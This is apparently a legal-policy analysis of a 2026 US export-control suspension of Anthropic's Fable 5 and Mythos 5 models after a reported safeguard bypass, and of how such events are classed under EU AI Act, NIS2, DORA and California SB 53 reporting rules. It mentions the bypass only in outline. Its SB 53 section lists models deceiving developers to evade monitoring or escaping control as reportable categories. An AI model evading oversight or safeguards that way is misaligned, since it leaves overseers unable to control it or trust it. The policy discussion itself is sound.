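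Rozenshtein gives the two facts that best support this suspicion. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth's remark shows hostility in the cabinet, but he runs a different department from the one that issued the order, and the remark doesn't show why Lutnick signed it.

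However, officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. This was a restricted launch rather than a suspension, and OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed. Although the think tank accuses the administration of a long history of targeting its enemies, it accepts that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate".

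The public evidence is consistent with the government acting on a real security concern, a grudge, or both. Anthropic can class the event without knowing which, because the safeguard had the same weakness whatever the motive.

### How the models came back

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. He wrote in a second letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Bove, the list included more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

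Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It went to known organisations, which could be checked one by one. Officials couldn't check the general public that way, so Fable 5's return depended much more on its safeguards, where the reported weakness was.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some news reports say the episode lasted two weeks, and others say three. The controls were in force for 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited somewhat longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners. A record of the suspension therefore needs a separate end date for each model and, ideally, for each group of customers.

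The technical repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answers weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

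CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this describes CAISI's view fairly, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, which pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the government. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong and still judged one gap in them too dangerous, but the published accounts don't show whether it did.

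Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release;
- to investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for testing;
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
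- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry, and to contribute tests and tools that the government can use.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed the company's promises differently. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The suspension thus left Anthropic with a reporting duty that no incident law had imposed, and a severe penalty for breaching it. A company in this position should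 check the government's letter as well as its own announcement before deciding what it has promised to report.

### No injury, and a home government

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexual images that people had already made. In the American case, nobody alleged an injury. The government feared what a foreign intelligence service might do with the model, so there was no obvious group of victims to look for. Anthropic could still check whether anyone besides the researchers had used the technique during the three days Fable 5 was available. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses. Its public statements don't include the result of any such check, which would help in deciding whether the case was reportable.

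The other large difference is that the order came from the developer's home government. A foreign authority can usually affect the service only in its own country, and a company that dislikes its demands can leave, as DeepSeek claimed to have done in Italy. Anthropic couldn't leave the United States in the same way, because its headquarters and much of its staff are there. The order was also the first from a single government to end access to a model everywhere. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, but Italy had suspended ChatGPT within its own borders in 2023.

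People in Europe lost a service that no European authority had objected to. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis wrote that the order might have been a legitimate response or a disproportionate one, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports this last point.

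Foreign regulators also had much less information than they did after Italy published its orders. Lutnick's letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Regulators that wanted to know whether their citizens were at risk had to rely on press reports and on Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem small.

### Whether export controls suit this purpose

The legal question is whether using a chatbot from abroad counts as an export. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer is sent abroad. Mayer Brown notes that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that companies have widely relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law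 didn't cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the Commerce Department's possible reply that access to a model might give away its technology after all. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of it. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the human-readable code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a deemed export.

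Rozenshtein suggested instead that some of the model's answers would themselves be controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. This argument fits the government's concern better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

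The procedure is also in doubt. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. He may be right about the regulation, but Lutnick had also relied on the act.

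No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension can easily end before a judge considers it, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

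The best practical argument for export controls is their speed. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the government's case as one for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. If a bypass did give a hostile state a powerful new weapon, a month of consultation would be too long. But an order issued this quickly also takes the model away from people who would use it well. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders, for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5's restricted release.

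Some critics thought export controls would not achieve the government's aims. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign access to America's best models undercut the government's programme to export American AI.

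Anthropic agreed that the government should have such a power. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would suit Anthropic, since its competitors would have to meet the same standard, but they would also remove much of the suspicion that the government was retaliating against the company.

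The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing export law. BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models concern the government. Kessler was less enthusiastic about new rules and told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary path in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

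That order set up a framework under which developers can show new models to the government for up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licensing system. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, published by Lawfare in October, that the country now has one in practice. The administration had finished the framework in August but still had not published it, so it remained unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

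## Classing the event under the European Union's AI Act

A provider whose service has been suspended needs to establish whether a serious incident has happened under the AI Act and whether the Act requires anyone to report it for that product. Harm caused by a chatbot may not have to be reported, even if someone is hospitalised, because the reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and systemic-risk models.

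### The test for a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident has happened if an AI system malfunctions, or something else goes wrong with it, and this causes at least one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply, suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
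- someone infringes obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This gives a test with three questions. Was there an incident or malfunction? Did one of the four harms follow? Did the incident or malfunction cause the harm? It's best to ask them in that order, since one "no" ends the inquiry.

The first question is usually easy to answer. The Act doesn't define "incident", but the European Commission says in its draft guidance that a system malfunctions when any of its functions doesn't perform as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. This definition covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The Commission also advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions.

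The second question rules out far more events. The Commission's examples of harm to health include a life-threatening illness, even a temporary impairment of a body function, a stay in hospital, and a psychological illness that interferes with daily life. Damage to property counts if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Sales lost while a chatbot was unavailable would be hard to describe as damage to property.

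For the third question, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident. A likely link is enough, and it may be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment. But the Commission excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors or from uses the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

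Marlow, the hypothetical health chatbot that quoted adult doses for children's medicines, meets all three parts. The wrong doses were a malfunction, the child went to hospital, and the parents had used the chatbot for its intended purpose. The child's case is therefore a serious incident, regardless of how the health ministry responded.

### Two reporting duties

The Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, in Article 73, and another for systemic-risk models, in Article 55.

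Most high-risk systems are those intended for certain sensitive uses. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists biometrics, policing, migration, the courts, education, employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The rest are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because millions of people use it, so ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, as normally offered to the public, fall outside Article 73.

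FaceBoarding at Linate airport is the suspended service that comes closest to being high-risk. The Act's high-risk category covers systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. FaceBoarding's classification would depend on whether the airport gate identified passengers or only confirmed their identity.

A serious incident, such as the child's hospital stay in the Marlow case, can fall outside Article 73. If Marlow is a medical device, its provider reports the hospital stay under the law on medical devices, and Article 73 requires an additional report only for infringements of fundamental rights. If Marlow is neither a medical device nor intended for one of the listed uses, Article 73 doesn't apply at all.

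Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to track and report these incidents under its Commitment 9. A provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

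Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. The Commission acknowledges this in its draft and refers providers to Commitment 9 and to its separate guidelines on general-purpose models. A model can affect people only once someone builds it into a system, so it is sensible to ask first whether a system containing the model had a serious incident, and then how much the model contributed. This reading fits the AI Office's text of Commitment 9, in which signatories promise resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and "the degree of involvement of their model".

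On this reading, a model provider may have to report an incident in a product it did not design or sell. If a start-up's legal-advice tool causes serious harm because the underlying model generates a false deadline, the model is heavily involved. In the AlienChat case, the Chinese court attributed the obscene outputs to components that the app's developers had added, so the model's involvement would be slight.

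According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting template for systemic-risk models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which fall outside the four harms. One example is the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters). A provider that checked only Article 3(49) could overlook such a breach, because a stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet.

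By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, including Commitment 9. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains that commitment. Meta had refused to sign. DeepSeek was not on the Commission's list of signatories, but Article 55 still binds it for any systemic-risk model that it puts on the EU market.

### What is in force

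The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawyers often describe this as postponing the high-risk rules, but the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73.

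On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, supports this reading, noting that the Omnibus keeps the existing dates for duties it doesn't specifically address. But Latvijas Banka tells firms that the reporting duty starts only in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules.

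Latvijas Banka doesn't explain its view, but there is a good argument for it. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus did postpone it. Until Article 6 applies, arguably no system is legally high-risk, so a duty on providers of high-risk systems applies to nobody. That is probably the better reading, though a provider that relies on it should record its reasons.

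Even after those dates, many high-risk systems will not be covered, because under the amended Article 111 the Act's rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 and left largely unchanged could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

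The Omnibus did not delay the duties for systemic-risk models, so in December 2026 Article 55's reporting duty is the one most likely to matter to the provider of a suspended chatbot.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, on 26 September, and asked for comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still called the document a draft after the Omnibus had passed.

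The Commission also says that the draft doesn't cover reporting for systemic-risk models. Its views on harm and causation are still the best available guide to Article 3(49), since both reporting duties use the same term. But a model provider that doesn't report an event because of a threshold in the draft is relying on guidance that doesn't cover its reporting duty.

### Sexualised images

The obvious category for the sexual images that people made with Grok is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Taken literally, Article 3(49) would cover every such infringement, however minor. The Commission reads it much more narrowly in the draft and would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale".

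The draft gives no number for "large scale". Its examples are mostly of discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity, or a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of certain backgrounds. In each, the system repeats the same kind of harm. An image generator that will digitally undress almost anyone in a photograph does this too, so it should qualify even if nobody has counted the victims. A single image that got through otherwise effective filters probably would not.

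The "repeated misuse" that Malaysia's regulator described would therefore have been a strong candidate if it had happened in the EU. Indonesia's finding of inadequate controls gives less information about scale.

The provider must also identify an obligation in EU law that someone infringed. The Omnibus made this easier by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A system breaches the bans if producing such material is its intended purpose. It also breaches them if that outcome is reasonably foreseeable, people can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

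An isolated failure of good safeguards is therefore not a breach by the provider. But the safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. A government that suspends a service over such images has publicly reported the misuse, so a provider that then does not fix the weakness will find it much harder to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

Users' deliberate requests don't break the causal link if the misuse was foreseeable. xAI could perhaps once have argued that it had not expected people to use Grok this way, but no provider of an image generator could argue that after January 2026.

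Besides the fundamental-rights category, the provider should consider serious harm to health, which has no large-scale requirement. The Omnibus's recitals refer to the serious and lasting psychological harm that intimate images can cause. This category may apply if even one victim develops a psychological illness that stops her from working or leaving home. A company that concluded too quickly that few people were affected could miss this.

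The large-scale threshold works badly for images of children. A single realistic abuse image of an identifiable child is grave but not large-scale, so under the draft an AI regulator might never hear of it unless the child's health suffered seriously. The provider may still have duties under criminal law and platform law. It would be unwise to treat the draft as a reason not to report such an image, particularly because the Act itself has no large-scale requirement.

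Article 73 also has a shorter deadline for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The article's wording could make such a breach reportable even if it isn't a serious incident. The Commission rejects that reading in the draft, so similar images appearing in three countries would affect the deadline for a report but wouldn't create a duty to make one.

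### Unlawful use of personal data

The GDPR protects the fundamental right to the protection of personal data, so a breach of the regulation can fall into the same category as the sexual images. But many such breaches fail the first part of the test, including some of those behind the Garante's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. The missing privacy notice was not a malfunction, because ChatGPT was working as OpenAI had built it. Nor was the missing legal basis, which concerned how the company had trained its models.

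The inaccurate information about people comes closer to qualifying, because the Commission counts misclassifications and drops in accuracy as malfunctions. One false statement about one person would still fall well short of large-scale interference, though a system that routinely invented criminal records might not.

The bug that exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles in March 2023 was a much clearer malfunction. The AI Act was not yet law, but a similar bug today would pass the first part of the test. The provider would then have to establish how many people the bug had affected and how sensitive the information was. The GDPR has its own duty to report personal data breaches, with a lower threshold, and the Commission expects the two duties to overlap in some cases.

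Unlawful processing can also count as an incident when the system behaves as designed. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases without their consent and raises some customers' insurance premiums. This fits poorly with the idea that incidents are unplanned. The Commission seems to care more about whether the processing affects individuals than whether the software has a bug. On that view, DeepSeek's transfer of what users typed to a ByteDance affiliate is a harder case than OpenAI's missing notice. If DeepSeek had done this to many Europeans, the interference would be large-scale, but the provider could still argue that no incident or malfunction had occurred. A careful provider would ask the AI Office for its view instead of relying on that argument alone.

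### A safeguard bypass that hurt nobody

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5 also began with a malfunction. The safeguard was supposed to refuse certain requests for help with hacking, but it failed to refuse some of them. This kind of misuse is foreseeable, since the safeguard was meant to prevent it.

No known harm followed, and Article 3(49) covers only incidents that lead to harm, with no wording such as "could lead to". On the public facts, the event was a near miss, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires a near miss to be reported as a serious incident. The American government's view that the bypass was dangerous doesn't change this, because the definition requires actual harm, however great the danger.

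The EU's cybersecurity rules are broader. Under the NIS2 Directive, an incident is significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. Lawmakers did not use similar words in the AI Act, which is a good reason not to stretch Article 3(49) to cover near misses, even though reports of them might be useful.

A provider should also check the template's category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The examples that act legal gives are cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which suggests that bypassing a safeguard is not enough on its own. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to answer requests it should have refused, but they did not break into Anthropic's computers or take the model. A bypass that let an attacker reach the weights or other customers' data could fall into this category.

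New facts could change the classification. If Anthropic's records showed that someone had used the technique to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient had died as a result, the event would be a serious incident rather than a near miss. "No known harm" is weak evidence until someone has searched the records. If the search finds nothing, the weakness may still require action under the developer's safety framework.

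### A block outside the EU

Indonesia's block on Grok was not a serious incident under the AI Act, because it was a government decision rather than an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and it didn't establish that anyone had suffered one of the four harms. The same would be true of a block inside the EU.

A foreign block can still alert a provider to a serious incident. Measure 9.1 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to look for serious incidents in their own monitoring and in outside sources, including police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A review of media reports should find the news that a country has blocked the signatory's chatbot. xAI signed the chapter that contains this measure, so it had reason to examine the Indonesian and Malaysian complaints and check whether the same outputs were appearing in Europe.

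The check matters because Grok used the same image generator in many countries. A weakness that lets users in Jakarta generate sexual images of women will probably let users in Lyon do the same. The provider should ask the foreign authority for the outputs that worried it, try to reproduce them in the version used in the EU, and search complaints from EU users for similar cases.

It's less clear whether harm that occurs entirely outside the EU is itself reportable. Under Article 73, the provider reports to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred, so there is no obvious authority to receive a report of an injury in Malaysia. Article 55 contains no such limit, and the AI Office supervises the model wherever people use it. If a death abroad involved a model also on sale in Europe, the safer reading is that the provider should report it to the AI Office. The case for reporting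 a violation of fundamental rights abroad is weaker, because the provider would have to show that an obligation in EU law protected the person affected.

### Harm from losing the service

The man at the rural clinic fell seriously ill because the health ministry had switched off Marlow, which the clinic relied on for translation. His illness easily meets the threshold for harm to health. Whether it is a serious incident depends on the other two parts of the test.

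The best argument that it is relies on the Commission counting temporary downtime as an incident or malfunction. The Commission makes no exception for government-ordered downtime, and the man would probably have understood his instructions if the system had been running. But the system was turned off deliberately, so it wasn't malfunctioning.

A subtler argument starts from the wrong doses, which were clearly a malfunction. They led the ministry to issue its order, the order removed the translator, and the man fell ill. If the doses had been right, he would probably not have fallen ill. Under the Commission's causation test, which depends only on what would have happened otherwise, the malfunction indirectly caused his illness.

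Neither the Act nor the draft settles whether the government's order breaks this chain. Courts often treat a third party's free and deliberate decision as a new cause, though less readily if the decision was foreseeable, and a suspension after dangerous medical advice is quite foreseeable. The Commission's own examples of indirect causation, however, suggest that the order does break the chain. In each, someone relies on a wrong output: a doctor accepts a bad scan analysis, or a bank refuses a loan because of a faulty score. The ministry acted to stop Marlow's wrong doses rather than relying on them.

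The order probably does break the chain of causation. Otherwise a provider would have to trace and report every injury that followed from a regulator's choice, including injuries caused by a mistaken suspension. Such reports would give the authorities information about the effects of the suspension but little about the AI system. This interpretation is not settled law, so a provider that learns of a death or serious injury during a suspension should get legal advice promptly and record its reasoning.

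The order should not protect a company in two situations. In the first, the company carries out the shutdown badly, for example by deleting patient records that the ministry had not told it to delete. That loss was not part of the order, so the ordinary test applies to it.

In the second, another company's product depends on the suspended model and fails in a way nobody planned. Suppose a hospital's triage tool (software that ranks patients by urgency) sends queries to Fable 5 and marks every patient as low risk when the model stops responding. Fable 5 is off because of an order, but the triage tool is malfunctioning, and a patient sent home as a result may die. The tool's provider would have to class the death as a serious incident and, once the high-risk rules apply, might have to report it under Article 73. The model's provider did little to cause the death but would be well placed to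 warn other customers whose products might fail the same way.

For critical infrastructure, the word "irreversible" excludes most suspensions. The Commission sets a low bar for a serious disruption, which can include disruption to social and economic activities, but a much higher one for irreversibility. Its examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of soil or water, permanent loss of essential records, and the destruction of a satellite that would take years to replace. If a power company spends three weeks balancing its grid by hand because its AI service is off, the disruption may be serious, but it ends when the service returns. If the operator's emergency workaround contaminates a reservoir, the disruption continues after the service returns. If a provider can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, the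 Commission wants an initial report.

### What banks, hospitals and other customers may have to report

Even if a provider doesn't have to report a suspension, its customers may have to. The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity rules for "essential" and "important" organisations, including many hospitals and energy companies. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A suspension affects availability, and the definition doesn't require a malfunction. An organisation must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to its operations.

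Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead, which requires them to report major incidents involving their information and communication technology (ICT). DORA's definition of an incident covers events that the firm itself did not plan. A bank in Frankfurt that used Fable 5 to screen payments had no warning of the American order of June 2026, even if Washington had planned it. In EU law, the security of a system includes its ability to withstand events that affect availability, which weakens any argument by the bank that nothing had compromised the security of its systems.

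Under both laws, the effect of the outage matters more than the outage itself. An incident is major under DORA if it affects critical services and passes at least two further thresholds, such as those for duration, clients affected and cost. A successful attack that risks data loss can also be enough. A bank that switched its payment screening to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening would probably have nothing to report, but one that had to stop payments for a day might well have to report the incident.

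| Law | Who reports | First notice | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations, such as hospitals and energy companies | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within one month of the second report |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first notice | Within one month of the second report |

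NIS2 is a directive, so each country's law sets the details, including which authority receives the report. A third law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, requires organisations that provide essential services to notify an authority within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts those services or could do so.

Customers may have only a day, so they can't wait for the provider's classification. They need to know when the service stopped, which of their functions depended on it, and whether a substitute worked. A provider can help by immediately telling business customers that a government order caused the outage and which models the order covers, even if it can't say when service will return.

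If the provider of a high-risk system learns that a customer has reported severe disruption under NIS2, the Commission would also treat the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act, provided that it is irreversible and a malfunction of the system caused it. If the customer instead attributes the outage to a government order, its report should not make the outage a serious incident.

Some organisations are both customers and providers, such as a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them, Article 73 avoids duplicate reports by requiring them to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The bank would therefore consider whether to report under DORA if its system failed for a day, and under the AI Act if the system had rejected applicants from minority neighbourhoods because of their postcodes.

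Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that finds a serious incident must also inform the provider. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This could easily happen after a suspension, particularly if the provider has left the country or its support staff are overwhelmed.

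### The notices that authorities send each other

A national authority that restricts an AI system under the AI Act has its own reporting duties. Article 79 sets out the procedure for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law (European Commission, *Article 79*).

When the authority has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the authority believes that the problem extends beyond its country, it must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it has ordered.

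If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system. A suspension would normally happen at this stage. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notice identifies the system and its supply chain, the alleged breach, the risk, the nature and length of the measure, and the company's arguments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the authority must also say whether the cause was a banned practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, a breach of the transparency rules, or a defect in the technical standards that the provider had followed.

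Other authorities then report any measures of their own, share any further information they have, and object if they disagree. If neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the measure counts as justified. For banned practices, which now include non-consensual intimate images, the period is 30 days. If there is a dispute, the Commission can find the measure unjustified, and the country must then withdraw it, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

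A separate procedure covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, and this notice includes the nature and duration of the measures, according to Springlex (2024), a site that reproduces EU laws. Under both procedures, other European authorities learn of the suspension from the government that imposed it, whether or not the provider has anything to report.

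The Omnibus lets national authorities act alone in fewer cases. The AI Office now has exclusive power to enforce the Act against most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same power over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls into the first category, and Grok falls into both because X is one of those platforms. A national authority that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before restricting a system in a national market, the Office must notify that country's authority.

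This also changes where some incident reports go. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision send it their serious incident reports, including those for high-risk systems. The Office must then forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company's representative is in Ireland and the victim is in Italy, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but this rule doesn't require it to inform the Italian one.

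When a report still goes to a national authority, Article 73 requires that authority to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them.

None of these procedures would have applied to Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, even if the AI Act had been in force. The Garante acted under the GDPR, which has its own rules for cooperation between data protection authorities. If an authority takes urgent provisional measures without waiting for the lead authority, Article 66 of the GDPR requires it to give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it may learn of a suspension this way, but the notice would be about personal data and need not explain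 how the AI system failed.

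## Classing the event under California, New York and other laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with catastrophes, and its list of reportable events is short. A chatbot's wrong answer that puts one child in hospital can be a serious incident under EU law, but it isn't reportable in California. New York has copied California's list almost word for word.

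### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. A hospital or start-up that only uses someone else's model has no duty to report under the bill.

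Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer's revenue does not affect whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

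After a suspension, the developer should first check which of its models was at fault. If Grok's images came from a separate image model trained with less computing power than SB 53's threshold, xAI had no duty under SB 53 to report incidents involving it. The Act only encourages reports about smaller models. The location of the harm matters less, because the Act doesn't require it to occur in California. The Grok images could still be covered even though the governments that blocked the chatbot were in Southeast Asia.

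### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident has happened if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

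The second and fourth kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

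An event without the required behaviours is excluded, however much harm it does. Suppose a criminal gang closely directs a model as it writes code to shut down several hospitals, and 60 patients die. On a plain reading, this is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because people supervised the attack and the Act covers a model's assistance only for weapons of mass destruction. The deaths would qualify if the gang had let the model choose its targets and attack them unsupervised.

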